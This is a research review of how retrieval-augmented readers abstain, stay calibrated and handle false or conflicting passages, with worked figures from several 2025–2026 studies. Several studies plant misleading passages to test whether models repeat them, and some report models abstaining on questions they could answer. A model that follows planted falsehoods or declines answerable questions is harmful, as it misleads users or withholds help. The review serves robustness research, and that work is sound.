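The risk-coverage curve plots the last column against coverage. The area under it is the average of the five risks, 0.20. Even a perfect ranking, with both wrong answers at the bottom, would score 0.13. The lowest possible area therefore depends on accuracy, so a reader can lower its area by answering more accurately without getting better at knowing when to abstain.

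Expected calibration error measures whether the confidence scores can be taken at face value. It sorts answers into bands of confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band:

ECE = Σ (answers in band ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in band − mean confidence in band|

With bands 0.1 wide, the top two answers have a mean confidence of 0.925 and an accuracy of 1, a gap of 0.075. The third answer, which is wrong, is alone in its band and has a gap of 0.8. The last two have a gap of 0.125. The weighted average is 0.24, and two thirds of it comes from the third answer, so the measure needs many more than five answers to be useful.

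Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a reader's confidence scores rank its answers usefully. A reader that reports 60% confidence on every question and gets 60% of them right has a calibration error of zero, but its scores can't be used to choose which questions to answer.

### Why a threshold can fail on new data

Suppose a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, and abstaining does neither. Answering is then worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 80%, so a developer with a well-calibrated reader would set the confidence threshold for answering at 0.8.

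Suppose a right answer adds 1 point, a wrong answer subtracts 4, and abstaining scores 0. On 100 familiar questions, an invented reader gives 60 answers above the threshold and 54 are right, so it scores 54 − 4 × 6 = 30. On 100 questions with a new kind of falsehood, the passages are more persuasive, and the same reader with the same threshold gives 70 answers. Only 42 are right, so it scores 42 − 4 × 28 = −70, which is worse than the 0 the developer would get by switching the system off.

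A confidence threshold for abstaining that worked on the old data can fail on new data for two reasons. The reader may have become more confident overall while still tending to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, in which case a few hundred labelled questions from the new data are enough to choose a better threshold. Or its confidence may no longer separate correct answers from wrong ones, and then no threshold will work. A risk-coverage curve on the new data can show the second problem but not the first, because it doesn't depend on any particular threshold. A test therefore needs both the curve and the results at the old threshold.

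A threshold that suits one model may not suit another, even on the same data. Shin and colleagues made two untrained models abstain whenever the average log-probability of an answer's tokens fell below −2. With this threshold, Qwen3-8B abstained on 5.0% of the questions that neither its memory nor the passages could answer, and Llama-3.1-8B abstained on 31.4%.

### Conflicting health evidence

*When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) is the fullest study of confidence under conflict. It uses 920 test items, each with a yes-or-no health question, a web page that supports the right answer and one that contradicts it. The pages are natural text from the same series of health misinformation competitions that supplied Amirshahi and Bigdeli's questions. The study tests six open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, one of them adapted for medicine. A model's confidence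 is the larger of the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no".

Each model answered every question in five conditions. The table shows averages over the six models. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Pages supplied | Accuracy | Ranking score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
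| None | 82.4% | 0.665 | 0.151 |
| Correct page only | 91.6% | 0.813 | 0.057 |
| Incorrect page only | 42.5% | 0.477 | 0.456 |
| Both, correct page first | 82.5% | 0.754 | 0.084 |
| Both, incorrect page first | 71.4% | 0.654 | 0.168 |

A reader that is very well calibrated when given a correct page may be poorly calibrated when given only an incorrect one. With only the incorrect page, calibration error was eight times as large, and confidence was unrelated to accuracy. Abstaining on the least confident answers in that case lowered accuracy by one to two points.

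The order of the pages affected the models' answers even though the evidence was the same. Every model did better with the correct page first, by an average of 11.1 points, and reversing the pages changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of a model's answers. The gap was 19.3 points for Phi-4 but only 2.1 for Qwen3.5-9B, which was not statistically significant. When asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B answered "yes" with the correct page first and "no" with it second, and was almost 100% confident both times. A confidence threshold can't catch that kind of error, but asking the question again with the pages reversed would reveal the inconsistency.

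#### A score that also predicts errors

Han and colleagues then tried to improve on confidence alone. They trained a detector, a simple classifier called logistic regression, to predict whether an answer is confidently wrong, meaning wrong with a confidence above 0.7. The detector receives the model's confidence signals and numerical summaries of the question and pages. Their conflict-aware score is

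score = 0.5 × confidence − 0.5 × predicted probability of a confident error

They used 80% of the items for training and the other 20% (184 items) for testing. They chose the thresholds on the training items, aiming for coverage of 75%, 50% and 25%, and applied them unchanged to the test items. The table shows selective accuracy in the two hardest conditions.

| Target coverage | Incorrect page only: confidence | Incorrect page only: conflict-aware | Incorrect page first: confidence | Incorrect page first: conflict-aware |
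|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40.1% | 47.2% | 75.9% | 79.6% |
| 50% | 40.4% | 60.8% | 77.6% | 88.0% |
| 25% | 39.2% | 72.6% | 79.7% | 94.1% |

When the reader saw only the incorrect page, the average gains over confidence alone were 7.2, 20.4 and 33.4 points. When it saw both pages with the incorrect one first, the gains were 3.6, 10.4 and 14.4 points.

The two methods didn't answer the same share of questions, so the comparison isn't quite even. At the 25% target with only the incorrect page, the share of test items answered was 22.1% with the conflict-aware score and 38.5% with confidence. Qwen3-4B answered 78.3% at all three targets when using confidence, probably because so many answers had the same near-perfect confidence that no threshold could separate them. The mismatch doesn't explain the gain, though, because the conflict-aware score was still ahead by 29 to 36 points for the three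 models where the two shares were within about three points of each other.

The result has two larger limits. The thresholds transferred to new items, but the detector and the thresholds came from the same benchmark and condition as the test. A detector trained on items with only an incorrect page has no examples of correct pages to learn from, while a deployed system may retrieve either kind and doesn't know which it has. The gain of 33.4 points therefore isn't evidence that the score would work on unfamiliar conflicts. The method also did worse than giving the models no page at all, which let them answer 82.4% of all the questions correctly.

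The test items may also overlap with the training items. Amirshahi and Bigdeli found only 49 usable questions in two competitions of the same series, so the 920 items from three competitions probably repeat many questions, paired with different pages. Han and colleagues don't say whether they kept all items that share a question on the same side of the train/test split. If not, the detector could have learned which questions a model tends to get wrong.

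Another experiment shows that the detector is fragile. Han and colleagues trained a second version to predict a large drop in confidence compared with the correct-page condition, as a stand-in for risk. With only the incorrect page, its ranking score was 0.460, compared with 0.718 for the original detector and 0.478 for plain confidence. The two detectors learned to predict different things, so this isn't a clean test of transfer, but it does show that a warning sign that seems reasonable can be useless when the reader is confidently wrong.

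### Why asking a model to abstain isn't enough

Developers could skip detectors and thresholds and just tell the model to abstain when it should. In August 2026, Setiawan tested this on three small models, Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, without further training. Each model answered 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 from HotpotQA, with five passages per question. In one condition all five were true passages containing the answer, and in another none contained it. For the misleading condition, Setiawan replaced the answer in one true passage with a wrong one of the same type and added four passages with no answer. This was possible for 532 of the 1,000 questions.

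The models were told to abstain if the passages "do not contain enough information." When the answer was missing, each model answered at most 1% of the questions. When given the misleading passage, they answered 41.6% on average, ranging from 13.6% for Phi-4-mini on HotpotQA to 74.3% for Llama on Natural Questions. Of these responses, 63% gave the planted answer and only 3% gave the right one.

The table compares this instruction with four other policies. The last column shows the share of questions on which a policy abstains even though the model had answered them correctly when given true passages and the explicit instruction.

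| Policy | Answers, misleading passage | Answers, true passages | Right answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Abstain if information is insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% by definition |
| The same, after step-by-step reasoning | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Abstain if memory gives a different answer | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts memory | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

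According to Setiawan, the instruction makes the model check whether the passages contain an answer, and a misleading passage does contain one. Reasoning step by step doesn't help because the model is still checking for the same thing. The last two policies instead compare the passages with the model's memory. They catch many more false passages but lose a third to a half of the right answers. The contradiction check, done by a separate model, also fails when memory and the false passage agree on a wrong answer.

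The title overstates what the experiment shows. None of the prompts warned that a passage might be false or asked the model to judge its credibility, a step that reduced harmful actions in the study by Kanaan and colleagues. The prompts also told the model to answer only from the passages, so it could follow its instructions without doubting a fluent passage that answered the question.

No other passage contradicted the false one, and the models could answer only 12.0% of these questions from memory, so the only safe policy would be to distrust any answer that rests on a single passage. The benchmark would reward this policy unfairly, because it never tests a single true passage among four irrelevant ones, which is common in real retrieval. Its true-passage condition instead repeats the one or two supporting passages until they fill all five places.

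The models abstained on 81.7% of HotpotQA questions with a misleading passage, compared with 52.4% on Natural Questions. Missing evidence may also explain this difference. HotpotQA questions rely on two supporting passages, and the misleading condition keeps only one, in altered form, so a model may have abstained because the other passage was missing, not because it detected anything false. Setiawan instead suggests that a swapped name disturbs the chain of reasoning these questions need.

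### Training a reader to abstain

Shin and colleagues teach abstention through preference training. They ask the untrained reader each question ten times without passages and count the answer as known only if the reader gets it right every time. They also check whether the retrieved passages contain the answer. They choose the preferred and rejected replies based on both results.

| | Passages contain the answer | Passages don't contain it |
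|---|---|---|
| **Reader knows the answer** | Prefer the right answer; reject "I don't know" | Prefer the right answer; reject "I don't know" and wrong answers taken from the passages |
| **Reader doesn't know it** | Prefer the right answer; reject "I don't know" and wrong answers | Prefer "I don't know"; reject every answer, even the right one |

Rejecting even the right answer in the last cell discourages lucky guesses. The method also adds two small classifiers to the model. Each predicts which cell a question belongs to, one from the question with its passages and the other from the question alone. The classifiers divide their belief between "the passages contain the answer", "they don't" and "uncertain". The conflict between them is

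κ = *a*₁*b*₂ + *b*₁*a*₂

where *a* is the belief that the passages contain the answer, *b* the belief that they don't, and the subscripts stand for the two classifiers. Suppose the question-only classifier has *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.1, and the one that sees the passages has *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.7. Then κ = 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.51. Training gives the example a weight of 1 + κ × (1 − uncertainty about the passages), here about 1.46, so that the model learns more from examples where the classifiers disagree and the evidence is clear.

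Shin and colleagues describe κ as a conflict between memory and retrieved evidence, but κ doesn't compare the answers from each. One classifier predicts, without seeing the passages, whether they contain the answer. A fluent false passage that contradicts a well-known fact won't necessarily raise κ.

The training set was 5,000 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, and the test set was 3,000 others from the same collections. The overall score, which combines the quality of answers and abstentions, was 0.545 for Qwen3-8B and 0.604 for Llama-3.1-8B. Divide-Then-Align, an earlier preference-training method, scored 0.465 and 0.524 with the same models.

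After the same training, Qwen abstained too rarely and Llama too often. Qwen abstained on only 40.8% of the questions it should have declined, but 71.5% of its abstentions were justified. Llama abstained on 75.9% of the questions it should have declined, but about half of its abstentions (49.4%) were on questions it should have answered. A developer who needs a particular balance between missed and unnecessary abstentions would have to measure it for each model.

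### Leaving the decision to a separate system

Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *SURE-RAG*, leave the reader unchanged and add a verifier that decides whether its answer may go out. A small language model compares the answer with each passage and estimates the probabilities that the passage supports it, refutes it or does neither. A logistic regression combines these estimates into a verdict on the whole set of passages, "supported", "refuted" or "insufficient". The system answers only if the verdict is "supported" and the score

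*s* = *P*(supported) − β × uncertainty

reaches a threshold. Qiu and colleagues set β and the threshold on development data, separate from the test questions. Uncertainty here includes disagreement between passages.

The verifier was tested on 4,026 examples built from HotpotQA, with complete, partial or irrelevant evidence, or with an answer that the evidence contradicts. Coverage is the share of examples answered, and risk is the share of those answers that the evidence doesn't support. At 30% coverage the verifier's risk was 16.4%, compared with 25.9% for averaging the same passage estimates. At 70% coverage it was 54.6%, slightly worse than the average's 53.5%. The verifier had little room to do better at 70% coverage. The risks at 50% and 70% coverage imply that only about a third of the examples had sufficient evidence, so any system that answered 70% of them would have a risk of at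 least about 53%.

Like the filter that Yoran and colleagues tested, the verifier would probably approve a planted answer, such as those in Setiawan's misleading condition.

Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, use a separate model to measure disagreement between the passages themselves. The model extracts the answer that each passage supports and gives it an evidence score. If a passage has a score of 8 for answer A and there are two candidate answers, its belief in A is 8 ÷ (8 + 2) = 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 is ignorance. The system then combines the passages one after another. For two passages, it multiplies their beliefs in different answers to get a conflict *K*, and their ignorance to get *h*. The combined uncertainty is

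*U* = *h* + 0.6*K*

and the system divides the rest between the answers in proportion to their support. It answers directly if *U* is below 0.35, explains the disagreement between 0.35 and 0.65, and abstains above that.

When two such passages both support A, *U* is 0.04 and the system answers directly. If one supports A and the other B, *K* is 0.64 and *U* is 0.42, so the system reports both answers, which is the right response to balanced evidence. When two passages support A and a third supports B, the result depends on their order. If the passage supporting B comes last, *U* is 0.47 and the system reports a disagreement. If it comes first or second, *U* is 0.22 and the system answers A. The formula thus reintroduces the sensitivity to order that Han and colleagues found in language models.

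Hossain and colleagues tested their system on ambiguous questions from CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions with web results. They report that 34.8% of its responses contained unsupported claims, compared with 45.3% for Corrective RAG, and that 51.2% acknowledged a conflict, compared with 35.2%. They adjusted both of their own system's figures using a comparison between human raters and the automatic judge but describe no such adjustment for the other systems, so part of the difference could come from the adjustment. Their system also abstained more often, on 39.2% of questions compared with 25.1%.

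At least one of their three figures for abstention must be wrong. They report a precision of 72.5%, a recall of 68.3% and an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, of 71.5%. By their own formula, the F1 score should be 2 × 72.5 × 68.3 ÷ (72.5 + 68.3) = 70.3%. Averaging over their three runs can't explain the gap, because the average of several F1 scores is never higher than the F1 score of the averaged precision and recall. The difference is small, but it is reason enough not to rely on a narrow lead in that table.

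### Results on data unlike the tuning data

Most of these results come from data much like those used to set the thresholds or train the system. Hossain and colleagues chose their thresholds on development data from the conflict benchmarks and left out MuSiQue's multi-step questions. MuSiQue therefore tests the thresholds on unfamiliar data, but its passages don't contradict each other. It can reveal needless abstention, but not whether the thresholds work on new kinds of conflict.

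Qiu and colleagues' verifier failed a stricter test. They applied it, without adjusting any thresholds, to HaluBench, a collection of answers labelled as faithful to their source text or not. Its F1 for detecting unsafe answers was 0.334, compared with 0.739 for GPT-4o, although it had been well ahead of GPT-4o on the HotpotQA examples. Simply pooling the verifier's passage estimates scored 0.486, so the part of the verifier that this pooling leaves out, which had helped most on familiar data, lowered the score on unfamiliar data.

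Qiu and colleagues conclude that checking evidence and detecting natural errors are different tasks, which fits HaluBench's longer answers and different labels. But the verifier may also have learned patterns that came from how their examples were made. On the HotpotQA examples, the verifier scored 0.895, and 0.837 without the retrieval scores that came from constructing the examples. A baseline that only measured shared words scored 0.610. The HaluBench result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

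The test by Shin and colleagues comes closest to measuring whether trained abstention carries over. They wrote questions about events from 2010 to 2025 listed on Wikipedia, with news articles as evidence, and tested the readers without retraining them. Their method had a higher overall score than Divide-Then-Align, which abstained on many questions it could have answered. For Qwen, their reader's F1 score on answers was about double that of Divide-Then-Align. They show these results only in charts, so a retained gain can't be calculated. The models may also have read about many of the events in training.

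It is also unclear whether the test includes false passages. The main text describes contexts in which the researchers changed key names, while the appendix describes one article with the answer, four related articles without it and five random ones. If the appendix is right, the test measures abstention when evidence is missing or irrelevant, which Setiawan's models already handled with a one-line instruction. It would not show how a trained reader responds to an unfamiliar falsehood.

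## What does the training cost when retrieval is clean?

A model trained to discount unreliable passages may also discount reliable ones. If retrieval is clean for most questions, a small drop in performance on those questions can cancel a large gain on the rest. The drop can take several forms, and each needs its own test.

| Possible cost | Questions that reveal it | What to count |
|---|---|---|
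| True passages rejected | Those the untrained reader gets wrong closed-book and right with clean passages | Answers the trained reader now gets wrong |
| Corrections ignored | Those whose answer changed after the model's training, with a passage giving the new answer | Answers that repeat the old fact |
| Needless abstention | Clean questions the untrained reader answers correctly | Replies that decline to answer |
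| Incomplete answers | All clean questions | Empty or cut-off replies |
| Weaker general ability | Tests without passages, such as MMLU | Change in score |

Overall clean accuracy hides much of the damage from rejecting true passages, because the reader can still answer from memory when it knows the fact. The hypothetical reader from the worked example of retained gain answered 35% of questions correctly without passages and 80% with clean ones, so at least 45 questions in every 100 depended on the passages. Training lowered its clean accuracy by three percentage points. If all of that loss fell on the 45 dependent questions, the reader now fails on about one in 15 of them.

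Testing only on questions the untrained reader answered correctly biases the comparison. The trained reader can only match that perfect score or do worse, so random variation between runs will look like a loss of accuracy from training. Researchers can avoid this by running the untrained reader twice, choosing the questions from one run and using the other for the comparison.

Released models already ignore some corrections before any training in discounting. *FIDES* (2026) uses the term "stubborn hallucination" for cases where a model keeps its memorized answer although a passage contradicts it. The paper's remedy changes how the model picks each word. It raised the rate at which answers follow the passages by 14 to 28 points over ordinary RAG, but it also makes a model follow false passages. Training data involve a similar trade-off. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* uses examples in which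 the model's memory is wrong and the passage is right to push the model back towards its passages, the opposite of training in discounting.

A drop in clean accuracy doesn't always mean that a reader has become suspicious. *Parameters vs. Context* found that fine-tuning on conflicts made some readers stop in the middle of an answer, giving replies such as "Consor" and "Fort Dear". Exact match marks these as wrong, although the reader had evidently begun the right answer. The paper adds a penalty for stopping early. It also keeps training examples where memory and passages agree, to protect ordinary answering.

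Narrow training can also reduce a model's general abilities. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B only to output the codes of relevant documents. Its score fell from 40.2% to 33.6% on MMLU and from 47.3% to 38.3% on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a text. Random guessing would score 25% on both. The paper attributes the drops to the lack of general-purpose examples in the training data. Document search is a different skill from discounting unreliable sources, but the result shows that these benchmarks can detect damage from narrow training, which makes the nearly unchanged MMLU scores in the SelectBench study more informative.

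### A clean baseline that was not clean

All these tests need a clean condition with no false passages. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) describes how a programming error spoiled one. The study gives an untrained Llama 3.1 8B three passages per question, mostly from FEVER, a collection of evidence for fact-checking. A program first alters some of the passages by swapping names, changing numbers or inserting a negation.

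In the first version of the study, the program calculated how many passages to alter as

*m* = max(1, ⌊3*p*⌋)

where *p* is the share requested and the brackets mean rounding down. This formula never gives zero. A request for no corruption altered one passage, just as a request for one third did, so the published baseline contained a false passage wherever the program found something to change. In one of its answers, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in "Madrid, Germany".

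Each run also produced an answer from unaltered passages, and 115 of those 147 answers were right, compared with 102 in the supposed baseline. Fasolino first attributed the gap to random variation and strict marking. But 14 answers were right with the unaltered passages and wrong in the baseline, while only one was the reverse. A reviewer thought this was too lopsided to be chance and asked for a search for the fault.

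The study's second version, with 1,911 new answers, checks that the two prompts are identical whenever no corruption is requested. The model still worded its answer differently in 11.6% of those pairs, but it got 115 right in one set and 114 in the other. The new program records which changes it made. When all three passages were meant to be altered, the rule for numbers altered all three in only 6% of cases, because most of the passages contained no number it could change. Fasolino therefore withdrew an earlier ranking of the three rules and scored the results by the number of passages actually altered.

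| Passages altered | Runs | Right answers lost | Planted value repeated | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 418 | 0.4% | 0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 511 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 289 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 105 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The column for lost answers covers only the runs in which the model was right with clean passages. The runs in the top row are a control because the program looked for something to change and found nothing. Abstention is a poor sign of resistance here because 57.6% of the answers that repeated a planted value also declined to commit to it.

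The second version also tested the model without passages and with irrelevant ones. The model answered 83.7% of questions correctly with no passages and 77.6% with clean passages. With three true but irrelevant passages, it abstained in all 147 runs, even though it knew most of the answers.

With passages, the prompt told the model to answer only from them and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". Without passages, it told the model to use its own knowledge. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, the model correctly named the San Francisco 49ers without passages but replied "Not enough information" with them. The instruction directly explains the abstentions on irrelevant passages and may explain much of the loss with clean passages. Fasolino acknowledges this difference in instructions. Supplying the passages while also letting the model use its own knowledge would show how much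 of the harm came from the instruction.

The 6.1-point gap is a difference of nine runs out of 147, and those runs cover only 37 different questions. Most of the questions are about famous people and places, and clean retrieval did not always contain the answer. On questions like these, training a reader to rely on its memory could even raise its accuracy with clean retrieval, so the harm would go unnoticed.

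### Three measures of harm from retrieval

Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, measured how often retrieval makes an answer worse when nobody has tampered with the passages. They tested 11 released models on 1,891 questions, with passages from Wikipedia and the collections supplied with each question set. Each question came with between 5 and 100 passages in three different orders. Let *f*(*q*, *k*, *o*) be the score on question *q* with *k* passages in order *o*, and *f*(*q*, 0) the score with none. The three measures are:

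no-degradation rate = share of all cases in which *f*(*q*, *k*, *o*) ≥ *f*(*q*, 0)

size robustness = share of cases in which *f*(*q*, *k*, *o*) is at least as high as with every smaller number of passages tested

order robustness = average of 1 − 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the score across the orders

Order robustness is 1 for a question that a model gets right in all three orders, and about 0.06 for one it gets right in only two. All 11 models scored above 75% on the geometric mean of the three measures, so retrieval from respectable collections usually did no harm. Robustness was much lower on customer-support questions that need long answers, partly because such answers vary more from one attempt to the next. In *Look It Up* (2025), live web search slightly lowered accuracy, from 0.88 to 0.86 in one comparison and from 0.85 to 0.84 in another.

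Cao and colleagues also estimated how much accuracy models lose by not being robust. If each model could keep the best answer it had given to each question with the same number of passages or fewer, GPT-5 would gain eight points and the small Qwen3-4B would gain 15. These are upper limits, because choosing the best answer requires knowing which one is right.

The no-degradation rate looks better for models that know less. When answers are simply right or wrong, retrieval can do harm only on questions the model gets right without passages. If *a* is closed-book accuracy and *h* is the share of those right answers that retrieval spoils, then

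no-degradation rate = 1 − *ah*

A model with a closed-book accuracy (accuracy without retrieval) of 35% would still score 65% if retrieval made it get every question it knew wrong and every other question right. Assuming it gets all the other questions right, dividing its shortfall from 100% by its closed-book accuracy gives *h*, the share of known questions that retrieval makes it get wrong. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* measures *h* directly.

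None of the three measures can detect a reader that rejects true passages. A reader that ignored its passages and always gave the same answer from memory would score 100% on all of them. Because a consistently wrong model can look robust, Cao and colleagues also multiply the geometric mean by accuracy. The invented reader would get 0.35 × 1.00 = 0.35 if it ignored every passage, and 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68 if it used the clean passages and had a robustness of 0.85.

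One of their experiments shows that relying on memory can raise robustness but lower accuracy. They asked each model for an answer without passages, then included that answer in the prompt with the passages. Robustness generally rose a little. But for every model except the Claude models, the best accuracy across the different numbers of passages fell, because the models made less use of the retrieved passages. Nobody had trained the models to do this, but training that rewards relying on memory could have the same effect.

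### Trained readers on clean passages

Several studies of training found little or no loss of accuracy when retrieval was clean. The detector that Hong and colleagues added to their reader changed clean accuracy by 0.1 points, and in the SelectBench study exact match on clean HotpotQA questions didn't change. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* reports no degradation when the retrieved passages are fully accurate. *Noise-Robust Abstractive Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2025) trained a model that shortens passages before they reach the reader. Including noisy documents in its training had little effect when every document it received contained evidence for the answer.

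These results are weak evidence about unfamiliar data. Hong and colleagues took the clean questions and the training questions from the same collection, and half of SelectBench's training examples came from HotpotQA. The compressor isn't a reader, so its result doesn't show whether a reader would start to distrust true passages.

Practice at answering questions can also hide a loss of accuracy. The reader that Tu and colleagues trained gained 4.6 points on the original passages, but ordinary training on the same questions might have raised its score more. Suppose an untrained reader scores 80% on clean retrieval, one given ordinary training scores 85%, and one trained to discount bad passages scores 82%. Training in discounting seems to add two points when compared with no training, but it yields three points less than ordinary training.

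Lee and colleagues report some of the few results on unfamiliar questions with clean retrieval. They tested a published version of InstructRAG, a method that trains a reader model to explain how the right answer follows from noisy passages. This version had been trained on 2WikiMultiHopQA. When the retrieved passages contained the answer, its accuracy on Natural Questions was 76.9%, compared with 79.2% for Llama-3-8B without this training. It did better than Llama-3-8B by 1.1 points on HotpotQA and by 4.0 points on SciQ, a set of school science questions.

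When the passages didn't contain the answer, InstructRAG did worse than the untrained model on all three sets, by 0.9 to 3.2 points. Training had probably made it worse at answering from memory, a loss that often doesn't show when retrieval is clean. Passages that contain the answer may still be mixed with irrelevant ones, so testing on questions with such passages only approximates clean retrieval.

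In the same paper, teaching rejection alone slightly lowered accuracy. After only the first stage of the method, which teaches the model to write nothing when no passage helps, accuracy was lower than the untrained model's on all five question sets in the comparison, and the average fell from 62.1% to 61.2%. Lee and colleagues attribute the loss to the model suppressing useful evidence. With both stages, the average rose to 68.5%.

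The largest loss on ordinary retrieval was in Misrahi and colleagues' study, where the two larger models lost 12 points on long-answer questions. This probably happened because the models were trained on short answers, not because they learned to distrust sources. A study of discounting should therefore train its control on answers of the same form.

### When the training pays

Whether a cost is acceptable depends on how often retrieval is contaminated. Suppose training loses *c* points of accuracy on clean questions and gains *g* points on contaminated ones, and a share *p* of questions is contaminated. The overall change in accuracy is

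*pg* − (1 − *p*)*c*

This is positive when

*p* > *c* ÷ (*c* + *g*)

The invented reader lost three points on clean retrieval and gained 15 on the familiar falsehood, so its training helps overall when more than 3 ÷ 18, or about 17%, of questions are contaminated. It gained only five points on the new falsehood, which raises the break-even rate to 3 ÷ 8, or about 38%. In general, if training loses *c* points on clean retrieval and gains *g* on the familiar falsehood, and a fraction *r* of that gain carries over to a new one, the break-even rate is *c* ÷ (*c* + *rg*). If the invented reader had retained a tenth of its gain, the training would help overall only when more than two thirds of questions were contaminated.

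The break-even rate is a percentage of questions, and a question is contaminated if even one of its retrieved passages is false. If a system retrieves five passages per question and each is independently false 3.6% of the time, 17% of questions would be contaminated, rising to 38% if each passage is false 9% of the time. Real false passages tend to cluster on certain topics, so the same number would contaminate fewer questions.

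Small errors in the measured loss can change the break-even rate a lot. Suppose the invented reader answered 1,000 clean questions, and training made 60 correct answers wrong and corrected 30 wrong ones. The loss is three points, with a 95% interval from about 1.2 to 4.9. The break-even rate for the new falsehood could then be anywhere from 19% to 49%, even if the five-point gain were known exactly. A test of clean retrieval therefore needs at least as many questions as a test of false passages.

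Accuracy also scores an abstention the same as a wrong answer. Suppose instead that a right answer is worth 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*w*. On clean retrieval, training gave the invented reader three fewer right answers per 100 questions and two fewer wrong ones, which changes its score by −3 + 2*w*. On the new falsehood, it gave five more right answers and 15 fewer wrong ones, a change of 5 + 15*w*. If *w* is 1, the break-even rate falls from 38% to about 5%. If *w* is above 1.5, training raises the score even when retrieval is always clean.

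Little is known about how often real retrieval returns false passages. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected 458 questions with an average of 9.2 Google results each. Expert annotators recorded whether and why the results disagreed, and attributed the disagreement to misinformation for only five questions (1.1%) and to outdated information for 62 (13.5%). In one of the five, a page gave the date of a television season's finale as the season's release date. The researchers suggest that search engines keep most misinformation out of their top results.

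They also warn that they chose the questions from collections known for conflicting evidence, so these shares don't describe ordinary searches. The misinformation figure may be too low, because the annotators were looking for disagreement. If every result repeated the same false claim, the question could count as having no conflict. Five cases are too few for a test, and *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026), which reuses the collection, had to plant more misinformation.

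Contamination can be much higher in other sources. In RAGuard, a search for five Reddit posts per claim returned at least one post labelled misleading for 44.8% of claims. If all of those claims counted as contaminated with the new falsehood, the invented reader's training would raise overall accuracy by 0.6 points. At the 1.1% contamination rate found in the Google results, it would lower accuracy by 2.9 points.
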